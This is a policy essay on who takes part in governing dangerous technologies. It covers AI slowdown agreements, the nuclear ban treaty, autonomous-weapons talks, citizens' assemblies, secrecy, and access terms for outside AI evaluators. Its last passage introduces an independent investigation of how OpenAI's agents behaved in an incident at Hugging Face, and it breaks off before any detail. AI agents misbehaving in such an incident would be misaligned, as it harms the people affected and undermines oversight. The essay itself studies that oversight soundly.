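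A government that wants developers to slow down can avoid most of the antitrust problem by setting the limit itself, because a company that obeys a legal limit isn't conspiring with anyone. An international agreement that each country wrote into its own law would also protect companies better than an American exemption, which wouldn't bind the European Commission. Companies would still need to discuss how to measure a training run, and officials should attend those meetings, keep a record and let smaller developers take part. These measures would answer Gomez's objection that a small group of companies could write the rules while protected by a waiver.

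### Rivals, Chinese companies and open models

Only a few companies lead AI development, so one refusal can undo an agreement among the rest. A company that slows down may lose customers and researchers to one that doesn't, and may not win them back. The companies also compete over reputation, which gives each some reason to present its own safety measures as the ones everyone should copy. Negotiators who consult only one developer may adopt a standard that suits its products.

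Chinese developers are the most obvious absentees. Alibaba and Tencent went to Bletchley, and three Chinese companies made the Seoul promises, but METR's count of twelve companies with safety frameworks included none of those three. No Chinese company briefed the Security Council or signed the White House Accord. In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, made safety commitments through a domestic industry alliance. Some resembled Western commitments, such as having a team try to make the model misbehave before release.

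Amodei's essay is unlikely to get Chinese companies to take part, because it combines slowing AI development with tighter limits on the chips that China can buy. The state-run *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and exclude it from global governance, as the blogger Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Western governments also can't easily invite Chinese firms without Beijing's approval. It would be more practical for each government to bring engineers from its own AI developers to technical meetings, on subjects such as how to recognise a serious incident. The planned US-China incident channel could start with such meetings.

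Developers of open-weight models, who publish the weights for anyone to download, need different rules. A company that keeps its weights private can watch how people use the model and withdraw it. Nobody can recall weights once people have copied them, so tests and limits have to come before release. At the Security Council, Delangue argued that openness helps security, because he thought attacks would increasingly come from closed systems while defenders relied on open tools, which are cheaper and available worldwide, according to Legit.ng's *AI CEOs warn UN council of dangers posed by unchecked artificial intelligence* (2026). Delangue's company hosts open models, while Altman and Amodei sell closed ones, so all three have an interest in the answer, and a meeting needs both kinds of company to hear both sides.

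### Chip and cloud suppliers

Suppliers of chips and computing power take part less often than developers, and when they do, it is usually because they also develop models. Nvidia signed both the Seoul promises and the White House Accord. The chief executives of Microsoft and the chip designer AMD attended the White House meeting, along with Amazon's founder, but none of them signed, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The accord has no clause on selling chips or renting out computing power, so signing it would not have committed a company to anything in its role as a supplier.

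An agreement to limit AI training would need such a clause so that inspectors could check developers' declarations against chip makers' sales records. Cloud companies could also provide records of which customers rent thousands of chips at a time.

Suppliers aren't neutral, though. Microsoft owns about 27 percent of OpenAI. Amazon has made large gains from its investment in Anthropic, and Google's parent company has also made large gains from AI investments. A cloud company that reported a suspicious run might be reporting on a firm it partly owns. Chip makers also have customers to protect. Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer, faces allegations that it helped supply restricted chips to China. Inspectors would therefore have to compare the suppliers' records with each other and with something none of the companies controls, such as a data centre's electricity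 use.

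## Including campaigners, affected people and states without the technology

Campaigners, survivors and governments without a dangerous technology can influence how it is governed, even though they have no weapons to give up or records to show inspectors. They know what the technology does to people, and the governments can vote in the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In 2017 this was enough to produce a treaty banning nuclear weapons, despite objections from the countries that have them.

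### How the nuclear ban treaty came about

Governments had long discussed nuclear weapons as a matter of national security, on which the countries with bombs could claim to know best. The Red Cross helped to shift the discussion to the weapons' effects on people. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a Swiss organisation with wartime duties under the Geneva Conventions, had staff in Hiroshima within a month of the bombing, and Japanese Red Cross hospitals still treat survivors. The wider movement includes national societies, which provide relief in their own countries, and an international federation that coordinates them. In 2010 the ICRC's president warned diplomats that nobody could give adequate help after a nuclear explosion, and a year later the movement called for a binding agreement to prohibit and eliminate the weapons.

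Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted three conferences on the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons, in Oslo in March 2013, Nayarit in February 2014 and Vienna that December. Attendance grew from 127 governments to 158. Relief agencies explained what they could and couldn't do after a nuclear explosion, and scientists presented models in which smoke from a regional nuclear war cooled the climate and ruined harvests far away. Survivors of Hiroshima and of nuclear tests described their injuries and illnesses. Little of this evidence depended on military secrets, so countries without nuclear weapons could discuss the subject on equal terms with countries that had them. Any government could find out how many beds a city had for burns patients, for example.

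The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), a coalition of campaign groups founded in Australia in 2007, pressed for a nuclear weapons ban that countries could write without the nuclear-armed states. Many earlier campaigners had wanted a treaty that those states would negotiate and sign. ICAN also helped small delegations prepare for the talks.

In December 2016 the UN General Assembly voted by 113 to 35, with 13 abstentions, to start negotiating a ban on nuclear weapons. Campaigners could speak and submit papers, but only governments could vote. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away. On 7 July 2017 the participating governments adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons by 122 votes to 1, with Singapore abstaining. The Netherlands was the only NATO member to take part. Its government attended because parliament had pressed it to after a public petition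 by campaigners, but still voted against the treaty.

### What the treaty does for victims

The treaty forbids its parties to develop, test, make, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or to host another country's. It also requires them to help people harmed by nuclear use or testing and to clean up contaminated land under their control (United Nations, *States Parties to Treaty on Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons to Hold Third*). In the first draft, the duty to help victims applied only to states in a position to do so. Campaign groups and legal experts argued against this qualification, and the final text left it out. The change is better evidence of influence than the applause survivors received, because it affected what governments have to do.

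However, the stronger clause places the first duty to help victims on the government of the country where they live, which is often the country where the tests took place. A separate article gives states that have used or tested nuclear weapons a responsibility to assist, but none of them has joined the treaty. Kazakhstan, for instance, was the site of more than 450 tests when it was part of the Soviet Union, according to The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Leads Global Push for Nuclear Disarmament in New York* (2025). It now has duties under the treaty to the people those tests harmed, while Russia has none.

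An international trust fund would spread the cost. Kazakhstan was promoting the idea when it presided over a meeting of the parties in March 2025. At the treaty's first review conference, which ended in New York on 4 December 2026, governments put off creating the fund but promised to keep working towards it. They agreed to a UN-managed programme that will match affected communities with offers of help from governments, campaign groups and others, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure* (2026). A community may get nothing from the programme if nobody offers to help it.

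### Whether the treaty changed anything

The treaty had 75 parties at the time of the review conference, up from 73 in February 2025, and another 26 countries had signed without ratifying. Membership is growing slowly, and many of the 122 governments that voted for the treaty still haven't joined. The Los Angeles Times reported that all 75 parties and 26 signatories attended the conference, along with 46 observer states. The figures for parties and signatories probably overstate attendance, since they are the same as the treaty's totals. Only 55 parties took part in the March 2025 meeting, according to the Arms Control Association.

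Beatrice Fihn, who led ICAN when it won the Nobel Peace Prize, argues that the treaty banning nuclear weapons works by making them less acceptable, even to countries that haven't signed. In her chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks 2024* (Rockström, Obura and colleagues, 2024), she points to banks that have stopped investing in companies that make the weapons. She also describes how the treaty's parties condemned all nuclear threats in June 2022, after Russia had made such threats over Ukraine. Leaders of countries outside the treaty, including Germany, China and India, then did the same, and in November the G20 group of large economies called threats to use nuclear weapons "inadmissible". According to Fihn, American officials and the German chancellor thought such statements had led Russia to tone down its threats.

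This shows that the condemnation spread, but not that the treaty was the cause. China and India had their own reasons to dislike nuclear threats, and a war in Europe had caused widespread fear. Fihn's case would be much stronger if there were drafts or diplomatic cables that borrowed the treaty parties' wording. The effect on Russia also didn't last, since in 2024 it revised its nuclear doctrine to widen the circumstances in which it might use nuclear weapons.

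ICAN's current head, Melissa Parke, said at the 2026 conference that she thought the conference had influenced Britain's new inquiry into the treatment of its nuclear test veterans and France's recent expansion of its law on compensating test victims. The timing fits, but veterans and islanders had campaigned for these changes for decades, and neither change affects the number of weapons. Critics of the treaty have long argued that campaigners can embarrass democracies such as Britain and France but have no comparable way to put pressure on Russia or North Korea, so a successful campaign might disarm only one side.

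The other reading of the nuclear weapons ban treaty is that it binds no state that has the weapons. Britain, France and the United States said on the day it was adopted that they did not intend ever to join. The world still has more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026, leaving them without binding limits for the first time since 1972, according to UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026).

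The absence of the nuclear-armed states also affected the treaty's contents. Its text, in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), leaves the parties to designate an authority later to negotiate and verify the elimination of weapons programmes. Governments without nuclear weapons could agree to ban them, but were badly placed to write the procedure for dismantling them under inspection.

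Including the nuclear-armed states doesn't guarantee agreement either. Five of them belong to the older Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose 2026 review conference ended without consensus (UN News, *Review of landmark nuclear treaty breaks up without consensus*, 2026). The ban treaty's members did agree on a declaration at their conference, but they already shared the treaty's main aim.

Each reading is partly right. The treaty has created duties that victims can cite and given governments without nuclear weapons a forum that the armed states can't block, but there is little sign that it has changed any country's arsenal. Countries that rely on an ally's nuclear weapons are the best place to look for a wider effect, because campaigners can reach their voters and their governments could still change policy. So far the evidence there is discouraging. Germany and Norway observed the first two meetings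 of the parties but not the third. Japan also missed the third, months after its own survivors' organisation, Nihon Hidankyo, had won the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize. Japan's government had not adopted the policy the survivors were asking for, and under the all-affected principle that is when they most need a voice of their own.

Governments that wanted to copy the nuclear ban for dangerous AI systems would have an advantage over the nuclear ban's supporters, because most countries are customers for AI. A country that renounces nuclear weapons takes no sales away from the countries that make them. If enough countries refused to buy AI systems that hadn't passed an independent test, developers would lose money even if their own governments stayed out of the agreement. Like the nuclear ban's supporters, though, these countries would depend on outsiders, since they would need outside experts to design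 the test and access to the models to run it.

### The drafting dispute at the Council of Europe

Negotiators can also do the opposite and exclude campaigners to keep a powerful government involved. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union, began work in 2022 on a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Civil society groups were observers on its AI committee. In January 2023 the committee gave the drafting to a smaller group, open only to countries that might join the convention, including non-European countries such as the United States and Canada.

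The news site Euractiv reported that the United States had asked for the change because it didn't want to reveal its negotiating positions to people outside governments. Observers could still comment in the full committee and read the group's drafts, which the Council published in February and July 2023, but they couldn't hear who had asked for what in the text.

Campaigners said the closed drafting produced a weaker convention. The final text, which the Council adopted in May 2024, applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each country may either apply the convention's duties or deal with the risks in some other way. The convention doesn't cover national defence, and countries needn't apply it to activities that protect their national security. Campaign groups and academics had written open letters against such exceptions before the text was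 final.

The exclusion probably did not cause these exceptions. The American government had its own reasons for wanting a choice about private companies, and would probably have insisted on one even if campaigners had been watching. Other governments wanted American support enough to accept it, and the United States did sign that September, though a signature alone doesn't bind it to carry out the convention. Campaigners mainly lost the chance to find out early which governments wanted each exception and to challenge them at home. Minutes that named each country's proposals would show whether any government defended a position in the drafting group that it had avoided in the full committee. If several had, the campaigners' complaint would be much stronger.

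The reason for closing the group was also weak. A government may need privacy to explore a concession, but it can say in public whether it thinks a human rights convention should cover companies, which is a basic question.

### The campaign against autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons can select and attack targets without anyone approving the strike. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the person who switches one on may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of groups that began campaigning publicly in 2013, wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that humans can't meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) similarly asks for bans on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people.

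Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and takes decisions by consensus. Campaigners have contributed mainly by working out what a treaty might contain. The ICRC proposed a combination of bans and restrictions in 2021, and several European governments proposed a similar structure the following year. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) calls independent expertise essential to clarifying the risks and shaping the options. Human Rights Watch is describing its own work, but the similarity between the proposals gives the claim some support.

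Campaigners have also won majority support for negotiations, but that hasn't been enough to start them. By September 2026, 76 states supported moving to negotiations, including 70 parties to the convention, just over half of the total, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The same month, a group of government experts adopted by consensus a report on what an instrument could include. In October, 163 states voted for a General Assembly resolution calling for negotiations, with 5 against and 9 abstaining. Support there has hardly changed since 2024, when a resolution received 161 votes in favour.

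When the convention's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, Russia immediately objected to letting observers, including the European Union and civil society groups, join the debate. This blocked the agenda and stopped the meeting before noon, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. The Insider, a Russian news site, reported that Russia accused the EU of politicising the talks. Campaigners thought Russia wanted to avoid criticism of its alleged use of such weapons in Ukraine. Russia may also just have wanted to delay the conference, which an argument about observers would do even if their presence didn't matter.

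Several states that aren't parties to the convention were also shut out of the negotiations, and on the last day Egypt's delegation shouted at the conference president in protest, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian report based on the Guardian's coverage.

On 21 November, the conference agreed to spend two more years developing an instrument by consensus. The experts will recommend later whether it should be legally binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" but accepted that others might view it less favourably, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". Both descriptions are fair, because the parties had never before agreed to develop an instrument, but any one of them can still prevent it from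 becoming a treaty.

Activists blamed Russia and the United States. Diplomats told the Guardian that the Americans, unlike the Russians, had at least looked for wording everyone could accept. Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also preferred a non-binding text, so excluding Russia would not have produced a treaty.

Supporters could now do what ICAN did and negotiate a treaty in a forum that doesn't require consensus. Governments and campaigners did this for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Such a treaty could discourage exports and would give most of the world's armies a clear rule. But the landmine ban, long the movement's best example of a weapon becoming unacceptable, has recently lost members. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all gave notice in 2025 that they would leave, citing the threat from Russia, which had never joined. A ban without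 the main military powers can last for decades in peacetime and still lose the countries that feel most threatened when a neighbour outside it goes to war.

A sensible compromise would be to continue the consensus talks until 2028 while setting out now what happens if they fail. The seven countries that proposed negotiations in November (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) could announce that they will take the text to the General Assembly if the talks fail. Russia would gain less from delay if delay led to a treaty it couldn't block.

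### What Americans thought about the atomic secret

Most people don't belong to a campaign or have a survivors' association to speak for them, but governments can ask for their views directly. Pollsters began asking about the atomic bomb as soon as the public knew about it. Zaidi and Dafoe report that in September 1945, about 70 percent of Americans didn't want to share the secret of the bomb with other countries, while 90 percent thought the United States couldn't keep it for long. If the same people answered both questions, at least 60 percent held both views.

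These views may be consistent, since someone could think a lead of a few years was worth having even though it would end. But many scientists who also expected the lead to end concluded that the United States should use the secret to get an agreement while the secret still had value. The poll couldn't show whether the public would have accepted that argument, because its question was about sharing the secret, not exchanging it for inspections.

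Answers to the October polls depended just as much on wording. Only 17 percent supported international control through the UN Security Council, but 67 percent wanted the great powers and other countries to agree never to use atomic bombs in war. People liked the aim much more than the one institution the pollsters named. The more popular option was a promise with no means of checking compliance, close to what Gromyko would offer the following June and the American government would refuse.

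The public could be badly wrong about technical facts. In October 1947 about 60 percent thought the Soviet Union was making atomic bombs in quantity, almost two years before it tested its first. Yet General Groves, who had more secret information than almost anyone, was about as wrong in the other direction. The public was ignorant partly because of secrecy. At one hearing in 1945, people were shocked when Groves casually remarked that an atomic war would "only" cause 40 million American casualties.

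Politicians took notice of these opinions anyway. Zaidi and Dafoe write that domestic pressure led Truman to commit the United States to the principle of international control before his Secretary of State had sought anything from Moscow in return. Baruch worried about even small changes in support for his plan. Officials also tried to influence opinion. Groves may have been the source of the sensational stories about Soviet spies that appeared in February 1946, which increased support for military control of atomic energy.

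Polls are therefore a poor way to determine how soon a rival will build a weapon or how much computing power makes an AI model dangerous. They are more useful for finding out what people would give up for safety, as long as the question describes a real choice and its drawbacks. If pollsters ask only whether the government should share AI secrets with China, they will probably learn as little as pollsters did in 1945.

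### Citizens' assemblies on AI

A citizens' assembly gives people information before asking what they think. Organisers choose members by lottery so that the group roughly resembles the population, let them question experts, and give them time to discuss the evidence and make recommendations. A citizens' jury is a smaller version.

In 2019 researchers held two juries on AI in Coventry and Manchester, with 18 people each, to help Britain's data protection regulator write guidance. Over five days, jurors considered what to do when the most accurate system can't explain its decisions. For diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients, they generally preferred accuracy. For choosing job applicants and deciding which offenders should get a rehabilitation programme, they put more weight on explanations. Experts could tell the jurors how much accuracy they would lose by requiring an explanation,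 but not whether the loss was acceptable. The jurors' answer depended on what the system was used for, which a single poll question would have missed.

The People's Panel on AI came closer to international governance. The British non-profit Connected by Data recruited eleven people by lottery to follow public events held around the Bletchley summit in 2023. Their recommendations included a global body to govern AI in which citizens would take part alongside governments, companies and academics. No government at the summit had to respond to them. Their report is a good sign that ordinary people can follow the subject in a few days, but eleven people are too few to be statistically representative, so it is weak evidence of what the British public wants.

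Larger exercises can measure how discussion changes people's minds. That October, Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran an online forum for Meta with 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. They answered questions, read balanced briefing papers, talked in small groups and put questions to experts, then answered the same questions again. A separate group that didn't take part in the discussions served as a comparison. Participants tended to become more positive about AI, and were fairly relaxed about chatbots that remember past conversations or behave like humans, as long as users know. But Meta had commissioned the forum, and the questions covered how chatbots should behave, not whether companies should build more capable models at all.

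Assemblies also pick up the mistakes of whoever briefs them. If Groves had briefed one in 1945, its members would have heard that the Soviet Union might need twenty years to build a bomb. Organisers should therefore invite experts who disagree, and let members ask for other witnesses. Members may have to do without classified evidence about a dangerous technology, but they can still say what risk they would accept depending on which expert is right.

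A national assembly leaves out most of the people whom a catastrophe would harm. In 2021 the organisers of a Global Assembly on climate change chose a hundred people by global lottery, and local groups helped them take part in their own languages. A similar assembly could tell negotiators how people in countries without AI developers weigh AI's benefits against its dangers. Governments shouldn't treat its conclusions as consent, since people chosen by lottery have no authority to accept a risk for anyone else.

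### Signs of token inclusion

Survivors are probably the easiest group to include badly, because a conference can open with an hour of their testimony, thank them and start work on the text after they have gone. Testimony matters, and at the 2026 review conference Vietnam asked for it to have a prominent place in raising awareness of what nuclear weapons do, according to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference*. But someone who has lived with radiation sickness for decades also has opinions about which clinics work and who should run a fund. If organisers ask only about her suffering, they are using her to give the meeting moral weight. The UN's new programme for victims of nuclear tests will face this problem soon. Communities will have a real part in the programme if they can say what they need and refuse an offer that doesn't suit them.

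When outside groups are consulted is often a better guide to their influence than which groups are invited. At the Council of Europe, observers could comment on the drafts but took no part in writing them. Commenting can still be useful if the drafters have time and reason to change the text, but it is token if the comments arrive after governments have reached agreement or if nobody has to reply to them. Drafters could publish a short answer to each proposal, stating whether they accepted it and why. This would take little effort and make good advice harder to ignore.

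Large numbers of guests can also give a misleading impression of their influence. At the March 2025 meeting on the nuclear ban, 163 non-governmental organisations attended, about three for every state party that took part. This shows that the meeting was open, but a few people who had helped to draft the clause on victims may have had more influence than all these organisations.

A prominent speaking slot can mean just as little if the meeting has nothing to decide. At the UN's dialogue on AI in July 2026, Raman Jit Singh Chima of the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), a network of campaign and technology groups, gave a keynote address to the governmental segment. *APC's keynote address at the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (Chima, 2026) argues that digital cooperation has succeeded when governments worked with civil society, technical experts and companies. The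 dialogue doesn't negotiate rules, so no delegate had to accept or reject anything he proposed. APC will be better able to test whether governments welcome its input when one of them circulates a draft.

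## Sharing sensitive information with people outside government

Campaigners, scientists and companies need to know the facts behind a draft agreement to comment on it usefully, but some facts about dangerous technologies are secret. Negotiators can often share part of a secret safely. The right way to share it depends on what would happen if it leaked.

### Three kinds of secret

Very few people should have knowledge that would help almost anyone cause great harm. Examples are the design of a nuclear weapon, a way to make a virus spread more easily, and the details of an unfixed flaw in the software that runs a power grid.

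A military secret, such as how many bombs a state has, gives that state an advantage over another. Governments can share such secrets with advisers they trust, and even with a rival that offers its own in return. The United States and Russia did this for years by exchanging figures on their deployed missiles. The advantage usually fades, so most military secrets can become public eventually.

Protecting a company's income is a good reason to limit who sees its trade secrets, but not to withhold them from an inspector who has to judge whether a product could cause a catastrophe. Drug companies, for example, already give regulators confidential data on new medicines.

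One document may contain more than one kind of secret. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to the safety of its models. Some of it could help malicious people, and some, such as information on computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. A company in this position can cite danger to the public as its reason for secrecy when it is mainly worried about competitors.

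It helps to decide item by item what to share from a document. *Moving Past a Binary Framework* (Biggs, 2026) describes data sharing as a series of choices to release or withhold each item. Someone who summarises restricted data creates new data, which she can share while the original stays restricted.

### How Groves controlled atomic information

General Groves ran the American bomb project from September 1942 and controlled most information about it until a civilian commission took over at the start of 1947. Zaidi and Dafoe describe how his responsibilities grew from building factories to include research, weapon design, intelligence and eventually foreign policy. Because he decided who could know what, he could win an argument by pointing out that his opponent hadn't seen the evidence.

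Groves's most serious mistake was to overestimate how long the United States would be the only country with the bomb. He thought the Soviet Union might need twenty years to build one, largely because he believed it lacked good uranium ore. Szilard thought the Soviet Union could get the ore and build a bomb fairly quickly, as did Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw the government's wartime science. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the project's secrecy rules stifled their objections in late 1944 and early 1945. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

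Early in 1946, while the American government was deciding what to offer the Soviet Union, Truman believed on Groves's advice that the American monopoly on atomic weapons would last a long time. If he had expected to lose it in four years, he would have had more reason to trade it away, though the two governments might still have failed to agree.

Military planners also lacked basic facts about their own country's arsenal. In January 1946 they chose 17 Soviet cities as targets and calculated that the air force would need 98 atomic bombs, with another 98 in reserve. At the end of that year the United States had about seven. None of the bases in the plan had the pits that crews needed to load the bombs, or anywhere to store them. The planners were listing what they needed and may not have believed that 196 bombs existed, but secrecy kept them from learning how far short they were. The Joint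 Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, officially complained that Groves was keeping intelligence from them.

Bush, Conant and the Joint Chiefs all held high office and worked on the war, so the harm from Groves's secrecy wasn't limited to outsiders. The secrecy kept the people who could have corrected his mistake about uranium from doing so, though it didn't cause the mistake.

### What secrecy makes possible

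Groves was right that spies wanted the project's secrets, and Klaus Fuchs would have done less damage if he had known less. Secrecy also lets leaders make concessions they couldn't make in public, as Kennedy did over the missiles in Turkey. Zaidi and Dafoe, who are mostly critical of secrecy, cite President Nixon's approach to China and the Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization as examples.

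They also cite the Korean War, in which Soviet pilots secretly fought American ones. Both governments knew but didn't tell their publics, which made it easier for them to avoid a wider war.

The Oslo talks show that secret negotiations can include people from outside government. The talks began in January 1993 with meetings between Palestinian officials and two Israeli academics who held no official post. Israel could have disowned the academics if the talks had failed or become public too early.

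An international body may also get more information if it can keep secrets. In February 1993 the United States let the International Atomic Energy Agency show its governing board, in closed session, satellite photographs of suspected nuclear waste sites in North Korea. The photographs revealed what American satellites could see, so the American government would have been much less willing to share them with a body that published everything it received.

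### Ways to share part of a secret

Before granting a security clearance, a government investigates a person's finances, foreign contacts and past conduct. People who pass promise not to disclose what they learn, and they see only what their task requires. In the United States, they may also have to submit later writing on the subject for review before they publish it. This system works well for military secrets, but it makes them less independent, because the government they may need to criticise can end their access.

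Oppenheimer lost his security clearance in 1954, after years of official suspicion of atomic scientists, and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb was part of the case against him. The Energy Secretary annulled the decision in 2022, long after his death. Other advisers could reasonably have concluded that they too might lose their access if they gave unwelcome advice.

Advisers have more protection in a group that chooses its own members, such as JASON, whose mostly academic scientists advise the US government. In 1995 JASON studied secret data on American warheads and concluded that the country could keep them reliable without test explosions. It published a summary without the secret data, and President Clinton announced that month that he would seek a complete test ban. Other scientists could examine the summary's argument, although they couldn't check the evidence.

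National security clearances are little use in an international process, because the United States won't clear Chinese scientists and China won't clear American ones. The Chemical Weapons Convention instead relies on managed access, which British trial inspections had shown could work. In a challenge inspection, the host can remove papers from offices, cover equipment and log off computers. Inspectors may enter a random selection of buildings instead of all of them. They can also set their instruments to report only chemicals on the treaty's lists, so that a sample doesn't reveal what else the plant makes.

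If the host refuses full access to part of the site, it must make every reasonable effort to address the inspectors' concern in another way. Without that duty, a host could hide anything by calling it a trade secret.

The treaty also has confidentiality rules for what inspectors learn. A government can mark the information it provides as restricted, protected or highly protected. Inspectorate staff can see it only if their work requires it, and they sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave. The director-general can punish leakers and waive their legal immunity, and a special commission can settle disputes between a country and the organisation over confidentiality. Companies had few complaints by 2008, which suggests that similar rules could protect AI developers.

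Some information becomes safe to publish later. People who find a flaw in software usually tell the maker first and publish after a fixed period, often 90 days, so that the maker has time to fix the flaw but can't delay indefinitely. Groves himself used a form of staged release when, days after Hiroshima, he approved an official account of the bomb project that explained the general science and left out most of the engineering. The account showed scientists what they could discuss in public.

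Restricting access to part of a paper can fail if nobody has decided who may see that part. In December 2011 an American advisory board recommended that two research teams publish their conclusions about making H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets, but not their methods. Scientists who needed the methods would get them privately. No working system existed for choosing those scientists, and the board withdrew its objection in March 2012 after seeing revised papers. Journals published both papers later that year.

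The most promising method for AI is a trusted intermediary, who sees the secret material and publishes only findings. A sound procedure would have five steps:

1. The owner gives the intermediary the full material and the version it wants to publish.
2. The intermediary asks for any missing evidence and questions staff in private.
3. It writes its findings and marks those that depend on evidence readers can't see.
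4. The owner may ask for particular redactions, with reasons, but can't change the findings.
5. The intermediary publishes, and states whether the redactions removed anything important.

METR has done much of this for Anthropic. METR (2025) compared the full and public versions of a risk report, obtained further evidence in writing and in conversation, and judged the redactions justified on balance. In its review of a later report, on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) assessed the redactions against four criteria and tried to indicate which of its own conclusions relied on nonpublic evidence. In May, METR (2026) found that part of another Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a survey had problems with its size and framing. METR's approval of the earlier redactions is more believable because it has also published criticism of Anthropic's reporting.

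A machine can sometimes do an intermediary's job. Inspectors overseeing the dismantling of a warhead need to know that the warhead is real, but a detailed radiation reading could reveal its design. British and Norwegian researchers built a prototype that takes the reading inside a sealed box and shows only whether the object passed. Both sides still have to make sure nobody has tampered with the box.

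### What outside evaluators of AI may see

In September 2026 Amodei and Altman promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. At Anthropic, the evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety practices, report incidents and examine models during training, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. A month later, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic became more open as the talks went on, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, and announced its terms on 15 October.

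On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares three of the arrangements. The sources for OpenAI's terms are Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

| Evaluator | What it may see | What it may publish |
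|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Its findings, without approval, though Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Material for reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of one risk report | Findings that Anthropic approves |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Material within an agreed scope, for four months, and staff whom OpenAI selects | Reports, and an account of the conditions and limits of its work |

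METR can also dispute Anthropic's redactions in public, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. This right is useful because Anthropic would have to defend an unreasonable redaction. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the six evaluators are walled off from their colleagues at METR. This makes leaks less likely but also means the six can't easily ask those colleagues for help.

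OpenAI's assessors may see a lot too. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, "based on what each evaluation needs". But an assessor with a fixed scope is likely to find only the kind of problem that both sides expected, while an employee can come across one that nobody was looking for.

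Mother Jones therefore argues that OpenAI has broken Altman's promise. Mother Jones's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, so it isn't a neutral judge, but Mowshowitz (2026), a more sympathetic critic, agrees on this point. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomes the choice of assessors but notes that OpenAI presented the programme as a way to meet the White House Accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results, which a later programme with wider access could keep.

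Even an evaluator with good access may publish little that readers can check. In November METR reported that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR had used interviews and test scores for unreleased models, in a review that began before the September pledge. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote "We redacted a lot" in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that revealing the causes of the speedup would give away commercial secrets and help others go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but only the second would justify keeping the information from the public permanently. METR could help by stating how much of the redacted material falls under each.

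Government institutes have usually depended on the companies' agreement as well. In May 2024 Britain's AI Safety Institute published results for five models but identified them only by colours. Readers learned that safeguards were generally weak, but couldn't tell which company should fix them.

The European Commission is in a stronger position because the AI Act lets it request access to a general-purpose model, including the source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate the model. It must protect trade secrets. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine companies that refuse access, so its evaluators don't have to worry about whether a company will invite them back.

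Governments also have secrets that companies need. An AI developer can't easily test whether its model gives away nuclear weapons information, because the developer isn't allowed to know the right answers. In 2025 the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American warheads, gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish dangerous questions about nuclear technology from harmless ones. Anthropic used the list to build a filter without needing the weapons data behind the list.

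None of these arrangements would satisfy a rival government. China has no reason to accept the findings of an American non-profit that an American company chose, and the United States would have no more reason to accept those of a Chinese one. An international agreement on AI would need evaluators whom both governments accept, probably working in mixed teams, under confidentiality rules like those for chemical weapons inspectors.

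### The independent report on the Hugging Face incident

The investigation of the July 2026 incident at Hugging Face is a useful test of how much an intermediary can learn and publish. OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine how its agents had behaved. The three researchers published a joint report on 26 August. OpenAI wrote its own report, which they did not see before publication.

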